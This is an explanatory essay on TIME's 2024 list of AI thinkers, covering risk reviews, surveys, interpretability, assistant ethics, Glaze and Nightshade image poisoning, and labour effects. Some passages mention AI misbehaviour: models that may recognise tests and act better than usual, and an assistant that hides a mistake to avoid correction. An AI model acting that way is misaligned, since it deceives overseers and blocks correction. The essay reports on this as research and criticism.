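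This result is much less comforting than "low risk" sounds, because it depends on the models' limited capability, which Anthropic is working to increase. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, but that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

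Anthropic had the right to veto the October review, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported that it redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, and METR could disclose that it had done so. Criticism this blunt suggests that METR's judgements are independent, but it still relies on companies for access, which they can refuse. Barnes's case for regulation is strongest on this point.

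### Irving and government testing

Irving reached a similar view after eight years in industry, including at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *Geoffrey Irving* (Perrigo, 2024), he said alignment was solvable but progress was slow, so companies might build very powerful AI before they could control it. Even companies that wanted to put safety first were "not in a position where that's easy to do".

At the UK AI Safety Institute, Irving led planning for what the government should do if the institute's tests found a serious danger. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily, and Irving thought some pressure on them to cooperate was appropriate. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, and Irving became its chief scientist.

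### Grace's survey of AI researchers

Grace co-founded AI Impacts and led its research in 2024. That January she and her colleagues published *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of its kind. They had invited researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. TIME's *Katja Grace* (2024) reports that respondents answered questions about when AI would be able to do 39 tasks and how much 11 bad scenarios worried them.

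| Question | Combined or median answer |
|---|---|
| When is there a 10% chance that machines outperform people at every task? | 2027 |
| When is there a 50% chance of the same thing? | 2047 |
| When is there a 50% chance that machines can fully automate every occupation? | 2116 |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment? | 5% |
| How likely is this to happen because people cannot control advanced AI? | 10% |

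TIME's summary is slightly wrong in two places. TIME says the researchers all agreed that safety research needs priority, but about 70% wanted it to have more priority than it had. TIME also says the date by which researchers saw a 10% chance of human-level AI moved a decade earlier after the 2022 survey, but the paper reports that the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Even the new date is 18 years later than Ray Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

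Critics object to the wording of such questions, and the survey's results support them. Machines that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the two dates are 69 years apart. Losing control of AI is also only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI overall. These inconsistencies came to light because Grace and her colleagues gave different participants different wordings. They present the answers as evidence of what researchers believe, and warn that AI experts are not necessarily good at forecasting AI.

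The other main objection is that only about 15% of the people the team contacted responded, and those already worried about AI may have been more willing to answer. The team replies that the invitation revealed little about the questions and offered $50, so people had a reason to take part whatever their views. That reduces the risk of bias but can't rule it out, because nobody knows what the other 85% think.

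Grace's more general defence, which she gave to TIME, is that someone who listened only to "the loudest five AI researchers on Twitter" would get quite a different picture. This is persuasive for the claim that a substantial share of researchers take extinction seriously, since even a heavily skewed sample of this size contains well over a thousand who gave it at least a 5% chance, but it does little to support the forecast dates. The 2023 survey is also the most recent of the three that Grace lists in *Media*, so its answers predate every model discussed above except GPT-4.

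### Olah and interpretability

In *Chris Olah* (Perrigo, 2024), Olah says that researchers who really understood AI systems might be able to say when models are safe, "or whether they just appear safe". It is hard to tell the difference by testing behaviour, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists this among the limitations of its risk assessment.

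Amodei credits Olah as one of the first people to attempt a systematic study of what happens inside neural networks. A single neuron, one of the simple units that pass numbers to one another, often responds to many unrelated things, so Olah's team trains a second network to break the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each tend to correspond to one concept. The researchers look at which texts activate a feature, guess what it represents, and then turn it up or down. If the model's behaviour changes as they predicted, the feature probably helps cause that behaviour.

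In May 2024 the team found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to scam emails. When the researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer.

The method is still far from the safety check that Olah hopes for. The team acknowledged in 2024 that it had found only a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding everything with the same technique would take more computing power than it took to train the model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which a later model reached its answers, and got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. With this partial understanding, researchers can find a problem in a model but can't show that it has none. Fortune's profile of Olah (2026) still describes interpretability as an aim to reverse-engineer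 models, not as a finished tool.

### Askell and Claude's character

Askell, a philosopher, leads the team that shapes the personality of Anthropic's Claude. She previously worked at OpenAI, as did Barnes and Irving, making at least nine Thinkers who have worked there. According to Wikipedia's *Amanda Askell*, she left over concerns that OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority.

Anthropic described her team's method, character training, in June 2024. The team lists the traits it wants Claude to have, such as curiosity or honesty about uncertainty. Claude then writes messages a user might send that are relevant to a trait, drafts several replies to each, and ranks the replies by how well they fit the trait. Anthropic trains Claude on these rankings, while researchers check how each trait affects its behaviour.

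Perrigo (2024) reports in *Amanda Askell* that Askell mainly worried that people might treat a robotic-sounding system as an authority on everything. She hoped users would be less likely to accept its answers without question if it had a more human manner and openly admitted doubt. Perrigo also reports that she engineered Claude to deny having feelings or self-awareness, but Anthropic says it told Claude in training only that questions about self-awareness are hard and uncertain.

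In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, with Askell as lead author. It is a long statement of how Claude should act and why. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, but a model that has learned why a rule exists may apply it sensibly to a case its trainers never considered. Even so, a model could behave well in the situations its trainers thought of and badly in others.

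### Gabriel on what an AI assistant owes to whom

Gabriel, a political theorist at Google DeepMind, instead asks whose intentions an AI system should follow. In April 2024 he and a large group of colleagues published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a 274-page paper that treats alignment as a relationship between the assistant, its user, its developer and society. On this view, an assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense.

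| Who gains | Who loses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User | Society | The assistant helps a user write convincing fake reviews |
| Developer | User | It encourages a lonely user to keep chatting because use brings in revenue |
| Developer | Society | It favours the developer's position in answers about regulation |
| Assistant | User | It hides a mistake to avoid correction |

On this view, a perfectly obedient assistant can still be misaligned, because obedience protects only the person giving the orders. The paper does not settle how much weight each party should get, which is a political question as much as a technical one. Perrigo (2024), in *Iason Gabriel*, reports the paper's advice that companies should make agents disclose that they are AIs and should not exploit the trust of users who share personal data. They should also decide which actions an agent may take alone, which need a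 person's approval, and which it may never take.

The paper also advises against making assistants too human-like, which is in some tension with Askell's approach. Askell and Gabriel both want to prevent misplaced trust, but Askell is concerned about people who believe a machine knows everything, and Gabriel about people who become attached to it. A chatty, self-doubting assistant could plausibly reduce the first problem and worsen the second.

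Perrigo doubted that Google would follow the advice. He pointed out that its founders warned in 1998 against search engines funded by advertising, which is now the company's main source of income. In 2025 Gabriel and three colleagues returned to the subject in Nature, calling for a new ethics for AI agents.

### Bengio and Yao on keeping pace

Bengio was asked by TIME in July 2024 whether it was unethical to make the most advanced models more capable.

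He replied in TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* that safety work needs better machine learning, because an AI system has to be very capable to understand what people want and what its actions will lead to. But capability alone does not make a system safe. He concluded that capability research is acceptable if safety research keeps pace, and that safety research was not keeping pace at the leading companies.

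It is hard to decide what counts as keeping pace, since any company can point to its safety team. METR's October review offers one rough test. If a model is safe mainly because it can't yet do much harm, safety has not kept up. By that standard, Anthropic was failing Bengio's condition in mid-2026.

Bengio also rejected the idea that extreme risks distract from present harms such as bias. He compared the two to limiting climate change and adapting to it. He added that people who fear catastrophe have reason to defend democracy too, because a dictator surrounded by yes-men would handle extreme risks badly.

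He has since acted on both halves of his argument. He chaired the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Such a system could check an AI agent's plans and block any action that seemed too likely to cause harm. It is still unclear whether a system can be capable enough to judge a powerful agent while having no goals.

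Yao, a Turing Award winner, has trained many of China's leading AI researchers and founders. In 2024 he became head of Tsinghua University's new College of AI. In *Andrew Yao*, Pillay (2024) describes him as a leading voice on catastrophic risks, including AI that carries out cyberattacks by itself or helps people make weapons of mass destruction.

Wu recalls that Yao called for an international regulatory body in the autumn of 2023. Yao made the call in a joint statement with Bengio and other Chinese and Western scientists, which the Financial Times reported that November. The scientists also wanted governments to require advanced systems to be registered and audited, and wanted developers to spend 30% of their research budgets on safety. The case for an international body is that a national regulator can't stop a dangerous model built abroad, and that each country fears falling behind if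 it acts alone. Rivalry between countries also makes governments reluctant to give such a body real power.

Yao has kept up both his research and his warnings. Tsinghua University's page *Andrew Chi-Chih Yao* lists 2025 papers on improving the reasoning of language models and on selecting mathematical training data. Bengio would accept this kind of capability research only on his condition. In July 2025 Yao joined Hinton, Bengio and others in a statement from Shanghai asking governments to set red lines for AI behaviour and find ways to verify that developers respect them. The following month the United Nations agreed to create a scientific panel on AI, but the panel can only assess evidence and has no power to inspect a company or stop a model.

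## Economists, critics and inventors

Bengio and Yao mainly fear AI systems that do not exist yet. Several of the remaining 11 Thinkers worried more about what companies were already doing with people's data, pictures and jobs. A few others are inventors, and TIME's profiles of two of them do not mention danger.

### Kak on data and company power

Amba Kak co-directs the AI Now Institute, a policy research group in New York. According to TIME's profile, she doubted in early 2023 that ChatGPT would shake up Silicon Valley, and expected AI to strengthen the few companies that were already dominant. She said technology policy is about "understanding power" rather than the details of neural networks.

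In a 103-page report that year, the institute argued that the largest technology companies already had the huge amounts of data and computing power needed to train a strong model. They had gathered the data through search, shopping and social media. They also owned the data centres that smaller companies had to rent, so a start-up with a better idea would probably end up paying a competitor to run it. The large companies could also tell politicians that restraining them would help China.

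This argument has proved about half right. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as start-ups and now build stronger models than most of the older companies, which the argument gave little reason to expect. But OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and data centres, and Anthropic on Amazon's and Google's, so these older companies also profit from the start-ups' success.

In July 2024 Kak testified to the Senate about AI and privacy. A company that trains models has a reason to collect more data than its service needs and to keep it longer. She warned that without new rules, AI would carry forward the "extractive, invasive, and often predatory data practices" of the previous decade. Her institute favours data minimisation, a rule that companies may collect only the data they need to provide a service. This protects people more than a consent form does, because few users read what they agree to. The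 American Privacy Rights Act, the main privacy bill then before Congress, included such a rule but lapsed at the end of the session.

The institute has also called for a regulator modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which requires companies to show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. The comparison is weakest on testing, because a drug trial tests one product against a specific illness, while people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Approval would also be expensive, and the largest companies could most easily afford it, so this remedy for unsafe products could worsen the concentration the institute objects to. Exempting smaller models would help, at least until a small company grew large enough to challenge the leaders.

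Chinasa T. Okolo, a fellow at the Brookings Institution in 2024, studies a similar imbalance between countries, particularly in Africa. Governments there have little influence over the foreign companies whose systems their citizens use. For an earlier study, she and her colleagues interviewed community health workers in rural India about an app that would use AI to help diagnose pneumonia. The workers knew very little about how such a system works, which makes its errors hard to notice.

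### Zhao's tools for artists

Ben Zhao wants artists to have a defence that does not depend on new laws. Until recently, they could only ask developers not to train on their work. His group at the University of Chicago released Glaze in early 2023 and Nightshade in January 2024. Shawn Shan, a doctoral student supervised by Zhao and Heather Zheng, coded the algorithm behind Glaze, according to Innovators Under 35.

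Both tools make changes to an image's pixels that people barely notice but that alter what an AI model learns from it. Glaze disguises an artist's style, so a model trained on treated charcoal drawings might learn something closer to an oil painting and fail to imitate the artist. Nightshade changes what a model sees in the image, so that it learns, for example, to associate the word "dog" with pictures of cats. Zhao told the Chicago Maroon that Glaze is a defence and Nightshade "an offensive deterrent" against companies that take images without consent.

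Shan and colleagues reported in *Glaze* (2023) that in their own tests the tool disrupted imitation more than 92% of the time, and more than 85% of the time when the imitator tried to counter it. In a later paper they found that fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt what a leading image generator produced for a given word. So few images can be enough, even for a model trained on a vast collection of pictures, because only a tiny share of those pictures show any one thing.

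Other researchers have since found ways around both tools. In June 2024 Hönig, Rando and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* that simple steps, such as enlarging an image with ordinary software, could defeat Glaze. In 2025 another team presented LightShed, which detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and could remove the changes. TIME wrote in its profile of Zhao that Nightshade's changes "reliably" fool machines, which was a reasonable claim at the time but no longer holds.

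An artist has to choose a defence when publishing a picture, but a copier can save the picture and wait for a better attack. Zhao's group acknowledges that Glaze is not a permanent solution. It presents Nightshade as a way to make unlicensed images so costly to use that paying artists becomes the better deal. That could work even if Nightshade can be broken, as long as cleaning the images costs more than licensing them, but LightShed suggests that cleaning them is cheap. The tools probably still hinder careless copiers, but not a company that tries to get around them.

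Artists keep downloading the tools anyway. Zhao told TIME that Nightshade had nearly a million downloads by September 2024, and LightBox Expo's *Ben Y. Zhao* gives more than 13 million for the two tools together. These figures show how many artists object to the use of their work, but not how many pictures the tools have protected. Zhao, who is still at Chicago, fears that AI will repeat itself endlessly if people stop making original art.

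He now also advises state legislators, runs a nonprofit called ETCH, and has served as a technical expert in class actions, including one by authors against Anthropic. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle that case, a stronger deterrent than any software so far. It was a limited victory for creators, because the judge had objected to the company's library of pirated books but ruled that training on books was fair use.

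### Mollick's advice on using AI

None of the Thinkers is an economist, and none offers an estimate of how AI will affect growth or employment. Such estimates varied widely at the time. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, while Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% rise in global output over a similar period.

Ethan Mollick of Wharton told TIME that people should "always invite AI to the table", meaning that they should try it on every task they have. His reasons are that AI is "jagged", very good at some things and surprisingly bad at others, and that nobody can tell users in advance which tasks it will do well. His rule of thumb is that it takes about 10 hours with one of the best models to get a feel for it.

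Mollick worked on an experiment that supports the first point. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave business tasks to 758 consultants and let some of them use GPT-4. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced better results. On a task the researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it.

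That last result is a problem for the ten-hour rule, because people learn from mistakes they notice, and these consultants accepted wrong answers that looked convincing. Similarly, the programmers in METR's 2025 study believed afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster, when it had slowed them down. Ten hours of practice will teach a user that a model writes dull introductions, but it may not reveal subtler errors. Mollick's advice is still good for tasks whose results are easy to check.

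He made an exception for hiring, where he would "never" let AI make decisions because of its known biases. A model writing a reference is more likely to call a woman warm and a man competent, he said, although telling it to be unbiased helps. Wilson and Caliskan tested his concern about hiring more directly in a University of Washington study published that October. They put different names on otherwise identical CVs and had three language models rank them. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in 11%. An employer would not discover this by trying the software on a few applications, since each ranking might look sensible by itself.

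Mollick thought that schools, too, were making too little use of AI, partly because of a stigma. He wanted teachers to ask how it could help them and how they would know it was helping. Becky Pringle, another of the Thinkers, led the National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union. The union adopted its first policy on AI in July 2024. Under the policy, it accepts AI in classrooms but insists that teachers remain at the centre of education, which is also a position on jobs.

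Marques Brownlee reviews technology on YouTube. In April 2024 he called the Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant, the worst product he had ever reviewed. Some viewers complained that one YouTuber should not have the power to ruin a young company. Less than a year later, Humane sold most of its assets to HP and switched the pins off, which suggests that the product's flaws hurt the company more than the review did.

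Mollick criticized talk of human extinction more mildly than many others did. He said that much of the debate about AI ends up "cosmic", and that whether humanity will perish is an important question. But he found AI's nearer effects on education and work more interesting, and thought people had more say over them.

### Young workers since 2024

The nearer effects have proved hard to measure. The best-known American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The gap was 13% in the first version of this research, a year earlier.

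The 19% gap compares these young people's employment with that of their peers, so it does not mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if their employment had stayed level while their peers' grew by 23%. As the title suggests, the researchers did not find that AI was putting people out of work across the economy.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but it found no fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about blaming AI, because interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and many technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Both would have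 hurt young programmers even without ChatGPT.

The French and American findings suggest that employers are hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing experienced staff. AI is probably part of the reason in the United States, where the gap has widened. Mollick's advice to learn about AI by using it at work is little help to someone who can't get a first job. He has also worried that companies will stop giving juniors the routine work they used to learn from.

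### Kurzweil's dates

Ray Kurzweil has been forecasting for much longer than anyone else in the group. In 1999 he predicted that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, and he repeated the date at TIME's dinner for the 2024 list. He expects "the singularity" around 2045, when people will merge with AI through brain implants and become far more intelligent.

| Forecast | Made in | Result |
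|---|---|---|
| A computer beats the best human chess player before 2000 | 1990 | Right (1997) |
| Mobile devices connect to a global information network in the following decade | 1990 | Right |
| Most writing is by speech-to-text by 2009 | 1999 | Wrong |
| Computers match people in every domain by 2029 | 1999 | Open |
| The singularity arrives around 2045 | 2005 | Open |

TIME's *Ray Kurzweil* (2024) calls Kurzweil's predictions "eerily prescient" and mentions only one failure. But in 2020, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had volunteers grade 105 predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2019, and they judged more than half false.

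His method starts from a chart of how much computing power a dollar buys, which has grown exponentially for about 85 years. If the amount doubles every 18 months, for example, it doubles 20 times between 1999 and 2029, and a dollar buys about a million times as much in 2029. Kurzweil then estimated the computing power of the human brain at 20 million billion calculations per second. He worked out that a $1,000 machine would reach this level around 2019, and allowed another decade for the software.

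The hardware part of this forecast was wrong. A $1,000 graphics card in 2019 reached at most a hundredth of his figure. AI advanced quickly anyway because companies spent far more than $1,000. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the amount a dollar buys grows by roughly a third. Most of the growth has therefore come from larger budgets. Because budgets can't keep multiplying for decades, the chart is a weaker basis for predictions about 2045 than about 2029.

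Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised another objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that fast hardware is useless without the right software, and that writing it would require a deep scientific understanding of the mind, which gets harder to achieve as researchers learn more. This argument has held up badly, and Kurzweil's bet on computing power was closer to the truth. Developers did not have to understand the mind because they trained large networks on large amounts of data, and they still can't fully explain how the resulting systems work.

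In late 2026, the 2029 date looks much less eccentric than it did in 1999. It falls between Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding and for AGI. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster on the list, has moved towards it. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it has progressed so rapidly in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. Patel airs disagreement on his podcast, though TIME's profile notes a criticism that podcasts like his are too friendly to technology leaders. Two weeks after changing his mind, he published a debate in which the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation.

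Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 covers "every domain", so he could easily be right about most desk jobs and still be wrong overall. AI's judgement still lags behind its programming ability, as METR found, and physical work may take longer still. His prediction for 2045 has much less support. Brain implants so far help a small number of people with paralysis to control computers, and none has made anyone more intelligent.

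Kurzweil told TIME that nothing we have encountered so far would "doom humanity". He accepts that technology is dangerous, since a drone that delivers medicine can also deliver a bomb, but he thinks the benefits are far greater. But this reassurance relies on past experience, and his own chart implies that future systems will be vastly more powerful than past ones.

The benefit Kurzweil cares about most is a longer life. He says medical research gives people back about four months for every year they age, and that AI will eventually raise this to more than 12 months. But average life expectancy has risen largely because fewer people die early, which is different from slowing ageing in someone who is already 76, as he was when TIME interviewed him.

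### Karpathy, Gu and Lewis

Andrej Karpathy has done research at OpenAI and led computer vision at Tesla, but TIME's profile treats teaching as his biggest contribution. He was the main instructor of Stanford's first course on deep learning, and his online lessons reach millions. In July 2024 he founded Eureka Labs, where a human teacher would design each course and an AI assistant would guide students through it (Willison, 2024, *Introducing Eureka Labs*). The profile does not mention AI risk.

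He quickly changed his mind about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. In October 2025 he told Patel that they did not yet work well and that AGI was about a decade away. By January 2026 he was leaving about 80% of his programming to agents, up from 20% in November. In March he told a podcast he was in a state of "psychosis", according to Fortune (2026), and admitted feeling nervous about falling behind. Wikipedia's *Andrej Karpathy* reports that he joined Anthropic in 2026 to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. This makes him a colleague of Askell, Leike and Olah, though his job is to make models more capable.

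Albert Gu is best known for Mamba, a design for AI models that he and Tri Dao published in December 2023. Most language models are transformers, which compare each new word with all the earlier ones, so a text ten times longer requires about a hundred times as many comparisons. Mamba instead keeps a summary of fixed size, which it updates at each step by selectively adding new information and letting old information fade. Because the summary doesn't grow, a text ten times longer takes only about ten times the work.

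The summary saves time but loses detail. Transformers are better at repeating a long passage exactly, because they can look back at the original. Many developers have therefore combined the two designs, so Mamba has become more of an addition to transformers than a replacement for them. An early exception was Falcon Mamba 7B, which a research institute in Abu Dhabi built on Mamba alone.

According to TIME's profile, Gu's ultimate goal is a system general enough to handle anything, but the profile does not mention what might go wrong with such a system. He has continued the work, and ML Anthology's *Gu, Albert* lists a third version of Mamba among his 2026 papers. An undated speaker page, *Albert Gu*, lists him as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon and chief scientist of Cartesia, the start-up he co-founded.

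Patrick Lewis, of the AI company Cohere, led the 2020 paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, a program searches a set of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then answer from a company's current records, for instance, without new training. Readers can also catch errors more easily by comparing the answer with the passages. Errors are still possible because the search may find the wrong passage or the model may misread the right one.
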